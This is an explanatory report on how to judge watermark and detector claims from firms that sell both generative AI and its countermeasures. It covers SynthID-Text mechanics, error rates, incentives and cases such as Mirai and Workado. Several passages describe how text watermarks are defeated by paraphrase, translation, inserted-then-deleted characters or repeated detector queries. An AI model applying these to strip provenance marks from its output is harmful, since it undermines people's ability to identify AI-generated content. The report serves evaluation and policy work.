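# Judging safety claims from firms that sell both an AI capability and its countermeasure

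## Firms that sell both a generator and the tools to detect its output

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Many of the firms that sell these models also supply tools to identify what the models have made. Watermarks hide a pattern in the content as the model generates it, signed metadata attaches a signed record of origin to the file, and forensic detectors judge unmarked content by its features alone. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark generated content so that machines can detect it. More firms therefore have such a tool to offer, and information about how well a tool works usually comes from the firm that made it.

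Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is one such firm. Every Claude model it has launched since that date puts a watermark in all the text it writes, worldwide, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic holds the secret key needed to read the watermark and decides who may use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and for some business customers that must check their own Claude output. If a teacher accuses a student of handing in text written by Claude, the student cannot run the detector.

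Anthropic lists many cases in which the detector may miss marked text. Short passages may carry too little signal, and heavy editing, paraphrase or translation by someone else can destroy it. On six older models, the mark may also fail when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings, which control how freely the model picks less likely words. A positive result means only that Claude processed the text, perhaps just to translate it. A press office that writes its own releases and has Claude translate them could therefore end up with documents that carry an AI mark, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns. Anthropic's public accounts of the watermark do not include how often the detector misses a marked passage or flags an unmarked one, which is what a buyer would want to know first.

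A countermeasure is a product or feature meant to limit the harm that a capability can do, and a dual vendor is a firm that supplies both the capability and the countermeasure. Whether a reader can believe what a dual vendor says about its own countermeasure depends a good deal on the kind of tool, because outsiders can check some kinds freely and others hardly at all.

### How a text watermark works

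A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next and "sugary" is not. Normally a random number settles the choice between "overcast" and "grey". With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the word choices consistently match those the key would produce.

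*Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French developer Mistral's December 2026 announcement of its own watermark, uses coin flips to explain the principle. A secret formula, instead of a real coin, produces a run of heads and tails. The formula's owner can replay the run, which looks fair to everyone else, and a fair coin has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching twelve given flips.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text uses a key to choose each token through a tournament, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes step by step. The model draws several candidate tokens from its probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The method then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a pseudorandom number, called the g-value. It compares candidates in pairs,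 keeping the one with the higher g-value each time, until one is left for the model to write.

Suppose the four draws are "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey" and the other "grey" beats "windy". The key supplies new values for the final, and "grey" wins. After a different opening, the values would differ and "overcast" might win, so no word has a consistent advantage across the text. Adding rounds increases the key's influence on which word wins and makes the watermark stronger.

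To test a passage, the detector recomputes the g-values of its tokens and averages them. Text written without the key averages near the middle of the range, and watermarked text averages somewhat higher because the tournaments favor tokens with high g-values. The difference per token is small, so chance variation easily hides it in a short passage. That variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the passage's length, so a passage four times as long has about half as much.

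The key can't affect word choice where only one next word is likely. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", every candidate is "Mathematica", so the tournament changes nothing. Factual passages, computer code and lightly proofread text therefore carry little of the watermark. The strength of the signal also depends on settings the vendor picks. SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting preserves the probabilities behind any single response, while a distortionary setting shifts them and makes the watermark easier to detect. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which setting Claude uses, or at what strength.

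Google's image watermark shares the SynthID name but works differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that adds a pattern to the finished picture and a second network that reads it. The watermark can be added to the output of any image generator, which helps explain how easily other firms have adopted it.

### Signed metadata and forensic detectors

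Most signed metadata follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a generator makes a file, it attaches a small record of which tool produced or edited it, and the firm signs the record cryptographically. Any program that supports the standard can check who signed the record and whether it still matches the signature. Checking requires no secret from the vendor and no judgement about scores. However, a screenshot, a change of format or an upload to a website can strip the record, and the picture looks the same without it. OpenAI says in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it uses both metadata and watermarks on images because the metadata holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive.

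A forensic detector works without a key or a record. Its maker typically trains a classifier on human and machine-made examples to recognize patterns common in model output. Anthropic mentions one that it finds in AI prose generally, frequent use of the word "quietly". Pangram, which supplies such software for text, can examine the output of any model, even if the model's maker never marked it. Accuracy depends on how far machine text still differs from human text. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy, and researchers found that detectors of that generation flagged non-native writers of English more often than others. Those results are too old to establish how current products perform, and they do not apply directly to watermark detectors, which look for a key and ignore style.

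Gowal and colleagues say forensic detectors are generally less reliable than methods that establish a file's origin. They may well be right, but they are Google staff comparing their own product's approach with a competing one, so a buyer choosing between the two would want an independent comparison.

### Error rates and thresholds

Watermark detectors and forensic detectors both give a passage or a picture a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags it. If a detector flags 800 of 1,000 watermarked essays and 10 of 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, its true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. With a higher threshold it might flag 600 and 1, and with a lower one 950 and 80. The detector is the same in all three cases, yet its vendor could truthfully advertise either that it finds 95% of watermarked essays or that it wrongly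 flags only one student essay in a thousand. Either figure alone is of little use. Gowal and colleagues follow the usual remedy, which is to fix a low false-positive rate and then report the true-positive rate at that point.

Google's public version of the text detector uses two thresholds to classify text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. This is sensible engineering, but it gives a vendor another choice when reporting results, because leaving out the uncertain cases will usually make both rates look better.

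Passage length matters about as much as the threshold. The journalist Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own tests of its text watermark, textGrain, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector found about 80% of marked psychology passages at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and about 95% at 400 tokens. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public SynthID-Text code on two openly available models and, at the same false-positive rate, detected 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Their detector did little better than chance on code.

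These numbers do not show that textGrain is about twice as good on short passages. The two tests used different models and different material, and Nemecek and colleagues scored passages with a plain average, although Google also distributes a trained detector.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many errors. Google says people make about a million SynthID verification requests a day. If all those files were unmarked and the detector erred on 0.1% of them, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 files a day.

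### Who supplies what

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all mark the text and other media their models generate, and all three make their text detectors much harder to access than their detectors for other media. The table shows the situation in autumn 2026.

| Firm | Mark on text | Marks on other media | Who can check text | Who can check other media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID on images, video and audio | No public tool | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
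| OpenAI | textGrain, for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU and as an option for API customers | C2PA and SynthID on images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Anyone, by web page or API |
| Anthropic | Own version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA on supported files | Eligible organisations, in private preview | Anyone, with a free file checker |

Google has by far the widest reach, and says it had put SynthID into more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. For Google DeepMind, Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced a checking portal with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Seventeen months later, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a standalone platform open to everyone. The public portal accepts images, video and audio, but not text, which the 2025 plan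 had included. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that the terms forbid bulk checks by software, which makes it hard for outsiders to measure the portal's error rate on a large set of files.

Google warns on the portal that heavy editing can hide a mark and that false alarms occur very rarely, but it doesn't give a rate. The closest published figure is for SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners. In DeepMind's own tests, SynthID-O found 99.72% of marked images under the worst alterations tried, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These results are impressive, but SynthID-O is only related to the system that the public can query.

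OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images in 2024. It added SynthID to images on 19 May 2026 and to audio on 31 July, and announced watermarks for text on 5 October. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's verification page to check for C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company grants access to its text detector case by case.

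Google's competitors now use its SynthID watermark on their own output. Nvidia, the chip maker, uses it on video from its Cosmos models, and the Korean internet company Kakao has adopted it too. i-SCOOP reported in May 2026 that ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, would follow, although ElevenLabs was not among the four companies whose media Google's portal could read in October. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, expects Apple to join soon. OpenAI's claim that its images remain identifiable after a screenshot relies on Google's technology. A flaw in the image watermark could weaken the claims of several firms at once, so two firms vouching for SynthID on images do not provide independent evidence that it works.

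Anthropic depends less on Google for text, because it runs its own version of the watermark with its own key, and Google's detector could not read it. But to support its statement that the watermark does not harm quality, Anthropic cites both its internal tests and a trial in which Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers.

Detection is also becoming a service for businesses. OpenAI offers its file check through an API that other companies can build into their products. Nvidia's forensic tool, the Synthetic Video Detector, is a service for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, according to an overview by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. The public gets only a demonstration. Nvidia thus supplies a video generator, a watermark on the generator's output and a detector for unmarked video. Resemble AI, a voice firm, has moved its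 business towards detection.

### Conflict of interest and dishonesty

All of these firms have a conflict of interest, because each runs most of the tests of its own countermeasure and stands to gain or lose from the results. This conflict exists however scrupulous the staff are, so it does not imply dishonesty. Nothing in the record above shows any of these firms acting dishonestly, for example by publishing a detection rate it knew to be false.

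A firm testing its own watermark can honestly make many choices that favour it, such as which passages to test, how long they are, how they are edited, what detection threshold to use and which rivals to include. In October OpenAI said that textGrain had matched or beaten every other approach it tried, including SynthID for text. In December Mistral reported that its own watermark detected 91% to 95% of marked responses of 256 tokens at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, ahead of comparable versions of both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral's computer-checked proofs of the method's mathematical guarantees can be taken as correct, but the detection rates come from its own experiments. Both companies may well have reported their measurements accurately, but a buyer would still not know which watermark to prefer.

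The conflict of interest doesn't prove bad faith either. OpenAI published the 17% figure itself, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the six models on which its mark may fail. Such admissions usually deserve more trust than boasts, though a firm can sometimes profit from a countermeasure that looks weak.

The closed text detectors are harder to judge. OpenAI says that it keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could also keep altering a file until the mark disappears, and Gowal and colleagues list a cap on queries among the possible defences. These are reasonable grounds for restricting access, but the restriction also keeps most outsiders from measuring how often the detector is wrong, and a firm with something to hide would impose it too. A regulator cannot infer the motive from the restriction,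 and does not need to, because the missing error rates are a problem whatever the motive.

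## What the seller gains from a strong, weak or missing countermeasure

A company that sells AI-written text can lose customers if its watermark works well, because some of them don't want others to know they used AI. A company that sells detection benefits when people worry more about fakes. A conflict of interest can therefore bias a vendor's report in either direction, and the first step in judging the report is to work out which. A reader can do this before seeing any test results by asking what the firm would gain or lose if the countermeasure were strong, if it were weak, if the firm overstated it, or if the firm never shipped it.

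For a firm that earns nearly all its money from generating text, a strong watermark pleases regulators and schools and may prevent a stricter law, but it also exposes paying customers who pass off generated text as their own. A weak watermark loses the firm few customers and still satisfies any rule that only requires a watermark to exist. If the firm overstates how well a weak watermark works, it can keep both its customers and the regulators' goodwill until someone catches it. Shipping no watermark is the cheapest option while the law allows it. A firm that depends on selling detection has good reason to build a strong detector, because its sales depend on having one. But it also has reason to exaggerate how good its detector is and how bad the threat is.

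Knowing the motive helps a buyer decide which of the firm's statements to check first.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, and others only through use, such as the taste of a restaurant meal. Darby and Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), described qualities that buyers can't judge even afterwards. Their example was appendix removal. The patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased, and has only the surgeon's word that it was. Economists now call goods with such qualities credence goods.

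Buyers of an AI text detector often cannot tell whether it works. A teacher who checks an essay and gets the result "no watermark found" will rarely learn whether the student wrote the essay or the detector missed the watermark. Customers who buy protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic can tell more easily, because their site either stays up or goes down.

How far a detector is a credence good also depends on who may use it. An editor can make fifty pictures in ChatGPT, crop and screenshot them, upload them to OpenAI's public checker, and estimate roughly in an afternoon how often it misses. The editor can't run the same test on Claude's text unless Anthropic lets the newspaper into its preview. So the seller partly chooses how much the buyer can find out, which isn't true in the appendix example.

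In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer classify the ways a seller of credence goods can cheat. A mechanic can patch a brake that needs replacing, replace one that needs only a patch, or charge for work he never did. Similarly, an AI detection vendor can ship a watermark too faint to survive ordinary editing, sell a bank round-the-clock deepfake screening against a fraud the bank rarely meets, or take credit for a watermark that it switches off part of the time. Nemecek and colleagues point out that vendors have good reason to switch off a text watermark where the next word is nearly certain, as in much computer code, and that no vendor discloses how much of its output goes unmarked as a result.

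In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, under certain market assumptions, sellers behave honestly if buyers can either verify what they received or hold the seller liable when it is insufficient. So far, buyers of text detection have little ability to do either.

### What silence means

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argue that buyers should assume the worst if a seller keeps quiet about quality. This reasoning seems to protect buyers.

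Suppose five vendors' detectors find 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of marked passages, and buyers know the spread but not which vendor is which. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 59%, from each. The vendors at 95%, 80% and 60% can raise that expectation by publishing their rates. Once they do, the two silent vendors average 30%, so the one at 40% publishes too. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers correctly infer that its rate is 20%.

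By this logic, the error rates that Anthropic has not published for its text detector would be poor. But the argument works only if buyers know the seller has the figure, publishing is cheap, a published figure can't be false, and every seller wants to look as good as possible.

Anthropic almost certainly has figures for both error rates, since setting a sensible detection threshold requires estimating them. Publishing them should be little burden. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the missing evidence is inexpensive to produce, and that disclosing a watermark's settings would neither reveal the key nor make the mark easier to remove. They conclude that the evidence is missing by choice rather than because of any limitation. Disclosure does have a drawback, since an accused student's lawyer would no doubt quote a published false-positive rate, but that is hardly a reason for a regulator to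 accept nondisclosure.

False or selective figures weaken the argument more. Grossman and Milgrom assume that a seller may keep quiet but can't get away with lying. Outsiders can't check the rate a vendor claims for a closed detector, and without an agreed test protocol, even an honest vendor can publish only its most flattering true result. A vendor with a mediocre watermark can therefore find something to publish, and silence is no longer a reliable sign of the worst product.

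A seller's silence counts against it only if buyers infer bad news from it, and often they don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often said nothing and earned more by doing so, because guessers on average overestimated undisclosed numbers.

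The argument also assumes that a seller with a strong product wants buyers to know it, but a dual vendor whose main business is the generator may not want that.

### When a good detector costs customers

On 4 August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but not released it. According to the story's opening, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, staff had argued over the project for about two years, it had been ready for about one, and a person familiar with it said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". Internal documents described the tool as 99.9% effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. That figure came without a passage length or false-positive rate, so readers can't compare it with the rates that OpenAI published for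 textGrain in 2026.

OpenAI had also run surveys in April 2023, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) thought were the key to the story. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% believed such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison concluded that a watermark on one product among several good ones would put its vendor at a disadvantage and wouldn't work, since a determined cheat could use another model.

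OpenAI's public explanation, in an update the same day to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), was mainly technical. It said the watermark was highly accurate and effective even against paraphrasing, but less robust against translation or rewording by another model. It also said bad actors could trivially evade the watermark by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI worried that the watermark might stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. It had prioritised images, audio and video because people widely considered them riskier. The update did not mention the users who might leave.

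These were good reasons. OpenAI's later tests of textGrain support the worry about rewriting, though the 2024 method was different. But a detector that clever cheats can evade will still catch careless ones, and many schools would have welcomed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) judged that concern for the business model probably caused the delay. Since the technical and commercial reasons both favoured waiting, an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

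The episode counts against the idea that silence means bad news. Three months earlier, on the same web page, OpenAI had published error rates for a detector of images from its DALL·E 3 model. The detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, along with 5% to 10% of images from other companies' models. The August update gave no such numbers for text. A buyer following Grossman and Milgrom would have concluded that the text watermark was the weaker product, but OpenAI's internal figure for it was higher than the image detector's.

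Article 50 has since changed the incentives, because competitors that serve the EU must mark their text as well. OpenAI does about what the law requires, and marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Rijo quotes the company's explanation that a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The 2023 survey would lead one to expect this limited start, though engineering caution alone might also explain it. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, which would be odd for a firm that wanted to hide a weak watermark. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, the former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to this family of watermarks, is pleased about the law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

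Anthropic made the other choice in August 2026 and watermarked new Claude models everywhere, saying it did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. This was close to a test of OpenAI's survey question, because ChatGPT's text stayed unmarked until October. Some customers left. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises reporting by Business Insider, which found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled and interviewed four of them. One had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month. Slashdot quotes the same reporting on a freelance developer in the Czech Republic who gave the watermark as his main reason. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some users worried about clients or employers who scrutinise any use of AI,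 and that some admitted they did not want clients or teachers to detect AI work. A tool said to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. The company has an interest in playing down any losses, and only it has the subscription figures, but dozens of angry posts are few for a service of Claude's size. People often exaggerate in surveys what they would do, and the 30% who told OpenAI that they would use ChatGPT less may have done the same. If so, a strong watermark loses a vendor less business than OpenAI had reason to fear in 2023.

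The protest did affect which points were useful for Anthropic to make. Angry subscribers wanted to hear that the watermark doesn't spoil the text, and few would have been reassured to learn that it is hard to remove. *How Claude's text watermark works*, which Anthropic published that week, opens with assurances about quality, hidden characters, price and privacy. A regulator needs error rates more, and will probably have to ask for them.

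### When the threat sells the remedy

Resemble AI, the voice firm, faces the opposite pressures, since it sells detection of synthetic speech while giving away models that generate it. In *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, Ahmed (2026), its co-founder and chief executive, announced on 13 August that the company would stop selling voice generation to new customers and concentrate on detection, watermarking and related services. Existing customers keep their service, and Resemble's voice models remain open and free for anyone to use. Its open-source models, which include tools for watermarking and speaker matching as well as speech generation, have been downloaded more than 17 million times.

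There is no sign that Resemble keeps its models free to create work for its detector. At least one of them, DramaBox, watermarks its output by default. Free models are also good advertising, and Ahmed cites the downloads as proof of the firm's competence. But his figures for the danger (821 documented attacks and at least 15,736 victims in the first half of 2026) come from a report by Resemble, which sells the detector. Most of the files behind those attacks were images and video, which a voice model can't produce. Ahmed doesn't say how many attacks used Resemble's own models, and a buyer could fairly ask. The buyer should also ask how many of the errors behind the audio detector's reported 99.5% accuracy are missed fakes and how many are false alarms.

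In computer security, the capability and the countermeasure can be the same product, because a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a small group of organisations, reportedly including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". He compared it to building a bomb and telling people, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports his remarks at length, including his concession that some of the safety concerns are legitimate.

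Anthropic said it restricted access for security reasons. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash over reports of performance* (Nolan, 2026) adds that some observers wondered whether the company simply lacked the computing capacity for a broad release. A dangerous model, a sales campaign and a chip shortage would each lead to a short list of customers, and more than one of these explanations can be true. The motive would be easier to judge if we knew what the chosen organisations pay, whether volunteers who maintain important free software also get access, and whether the owners of flawed software hear about the flaws without first becoming customers.

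Altman has interests of his own. He runs Anthropic's closest competitor, and he also co-founded World, formerly Worldcoin, and chairs the company that develops it. World scans people's irises and issues them a digital credential that proves they are human. That credential becomes more valuable as AI gets better at passing for a person, and few companies have done more than OpenAI to improve AI in this way. His joke about the bomb shelter therefore applies equally to him. He may still be right about Mythos, but a regulator should give his opinion no more weight than any other competitor's.

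Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that warnings from AI leaders are the main reason the public views AI negatively. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which people always suspect companies of finding some new way to cheat them. An old example from computer security is the rumour that antivirus firms write the viruses themselves.

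The public record offers little support for the rumour that antivirus companies write viruses. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, wrote the 1988 internet worm. A New Jersey programmer wrote the Melissa virus of 1999, a student in Manila the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, and a German teenager the Sasser worm of 2004. None of them worked for an antivirus company. Investigators never found out who wrote most viruses, so these examples can't exclude every case, but other people wrote so many that the companies had little need to write their own. The most serious accusation against a large firm is that Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, doctored harmless files so that competitors' products would flag them as malicious. Two former employees made the accusation, which Reuters reported in 2015. Kaspersky denied it, and nobody has proved it.

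There is better evidence of security sellers exaggerating the danger. Before the Michelangelo virus was due to strike in March 1992, the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee told reporters that it might hit as many as five million computers. Antivirus software sold very well before the virus struck, but later estimates of the number hit were usually in the thousands or low tens of thousands. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, paid $35 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges. Office Depot's shops had offered customers a free computer check that began with four questions, such as whether the machine had become slow. According to the Commission, a yes to any of them made the program report signs of malware, whatever the scan found, and staff then sold the customer a repair. The repair is a clear example of a credence good, because a customer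 whose computer worked afterwards could not tell whether it had ever been infected.

One documented case does match the rumour, although it comes from a related trade. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. In 2016 it took over hundreds of thousands of home cameras, routers and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic, which is known as a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Three Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating it. Jha and White had also founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against DDoS attacks. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose own site Mirai had knocked offline, identified Jha months before the charges became public. Krebs reported that Jha and White would attack an organisation and then either demand money to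 stop or offer to sell it protection.

The Mirai case shows that the incentive can lead to crime, but not that it often does. ProTraf was tiny and had almost no reputation to lose, and its customers did not know that its founders were behind the attacks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell their generators openly. Hidden connections deserve more suspicion than open ones, so anyone buying detection from a small, little-known supplier should find out what else its owners do.

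### Reasons to rely on the maker anyway

A buyer who refused every countermeasure from a dual vendor would give up a lot. Only the firm that runs the generator can watermark text as the model writes it. Forensic detectors work without the maker's help, but a new model may lack the stylistic patterns they rely on. The maker has access to the new model first, so it can adjust its detector before the public release. Ahmed similarly argues that building synthetic voices taught Resemble how to recognise them. That is plausible, and a buyer can test it by comparing the detector's results on Resemble's own voices with its results on other companies' voices.

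The little that outsiders have been able to check also favors the vendor. Nemecek and colleagues list five assurances that Anthropic has given about its watermark. Outsiders can test only one of them on Anthropic's deployed system, the assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. It holds, though it was an easy promise to keep.

Reputation and the law give large firms further reasons to be honest. A company with millions of customers has far more to lose from a scandal than ProTraf had, and a breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a failure damages a firm's reputation only if people notice it, and nobody can see when a detector has missed a watermark. People who are falsely accused know the detector was wrong, but they usually can't run it themselves and so can't prove the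 error.

Experiments suggest that liability does more than verification or reputation to keep sellers honest. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), 936 participants played buyers and sellers under different rules. Sellers served buyers much better when the rules made them liable for insufficient treatment. Letting buyers verify what they had received helped far less than theory predicted, and a chance to build a reputation made little difference. Reputation probably matters more in practice, because a laboratory game leaves out newspapers, lawsuits and brand names. Even so, a buyer should check the contract to see who pays when the detector is wrong. A vendor that accepts no responsibility for errors gives buyers less reason to trust the confidence it advertises.

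A supplier that makes no generator has no generator customers to protect, but it has other interests. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection. In the week of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, its chief executive, Colman, wrote in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* that nobody could reasonably expect the makers of generators to build effective tools for their own oversight. He warned, fairly, of "a self-serving approach, intentional or not". He then urged the government to put its resources into detectors that examine unmarked content, which his company sells, and described its own models as "created without conflict of interest". But Reality Defender gains customers when people lose faith in watermarks, so its criticism of them needs the same checking as Google's praise of them.

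### A table of incentives

The table lists common gains and losses for each of the four situations. Readers can adapt it to a particular firm by crossing out what does not apply and adding figures where they exist, such as the share of revenue from generation. Including the other businesses of the firm's owners and executives also helps, because a list of OpenAI's products would not have included World.

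| If the countermeasure is | The firm may gain | The firm may lose | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Detection sales, goodwill from regulators | Customers who want to hide their use of AI | Revenue from generation and from detection, customer surveys, cancellations |
| Weak | Generator customers, lower costs | Buyers who can test it, fines | Who may use the detector, who pays for its errors |
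| Overstated | Sales or official approval on false grounds | Reputation and damages if someone finds out | Both error rates, the test conditions, the source of any figures on the threat |
| Missing | The cost of building it, customers who would have left | Markets where the law requires it | Finished tools that the firm has held back, what its competitors have shipped |

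## Turning a vendor's claim into statements that can be tested

A buyer can't check the claim "our detector is 99% accurate" as it stands. Accuracy is the percentage of texts a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. If one text in a hundred carries a watermark, a detector that never flags anything is still 99% accurate.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. It was a dual vendor that also sold AI writing tools, and one advertisement offered to make AI text undetectable. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the accuracy claim was false or unsupported. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model behind the detector came from an undergraduate thesis in Norway. The students had trained it to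 tell human-written research abstracts from ones written by ChatGPT. Workado relied on their result for academic text, although its customers mostly checked marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items. Workado had not run its own tests on such text.

Even the FTC's announcement of the case misapplied the word "accuracy", giving 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. In the complaint, that figure is the true-positive rate, the share of AI-written texts the detector caught. If half the test texts were human and both figures come from the same test, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. Its main weakness would then be missing AI text, which a buyer could not have learned from an accuracy figure.

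Workado settled with the FTC, and the final order allows it to advertise how well a detector works only if it already has competent and reliable evidence. The terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also require Workado to post a description of that evidence on its website. Any buyer can ask a vendor for a similar description of the evidence behind its claims.

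### What the number leaves out

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the general point that a test is most informative when its material resembles what the detector will be used on, including the subjects, languages, lengths, ordinary distortions and deliberate attacks. A buyer of a forensic detector should also ask which models wrote the test material, because such detectors often do best on output from the generators used in their training, and a school will soon encounter newer ones.

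A claim about watermark detection needs a separate figure for each text length. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but a detector may not be able to read the watermark reliably at that length. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simple watermark and a detector that could return "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". After 10% of the tokens were randomly replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. The simulated text lacks the structure of real language, so these rates don't apply to any product, but they show how much a vendor could raise its reported detection rate by testing only long passages.

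Editing weakens the watermark by more than the share of words changed. In SynthID-Text, each token's g-value depends on that token and usually the four before it, so replacing one token spoils up to five g-values. If an editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens at random, a g-value survives only if all five tokens it depends on are intact, which has probability (1 − *d*)⁵. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal, and replacing 25% leaves 24%.

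The detector can't separate the g-values that survived editing from the spoiled ones, so it averages them all together. Delbianco and colleagues warn that a vendor who overlooks this would claim its detector tolerates about twice as much editing as it does. In their simulation, for 4,000 tokens, the mistaken calculation gave a limit of 36% of tokens replaced, while the true limit was 20%. They also found that a detector with thresholds set on unedited text wrongly ruled out the watermark in about 10% of unedited marked texts, and in 80% to 99.8% of marked texts after 15% of the tokens were replaced. So a buyer should ask what editing the test covered and whether the vendor set its thresholds on unedited or edited text.

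An average over many languages can hide a bad result in one of them. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages that found uneven detection and text quality, and they know of no vendor that reports results by language for its deployed watermark.

Some reports give the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of naming a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random marked text higher than a random unmarked one. It helps researchers compare methods in a laboratory, but a teacher has to act on a yes or a no. NIST notes that some experts fix the false-positive rate very low, such as at 0.01%, because a false accusation can do serious harm.

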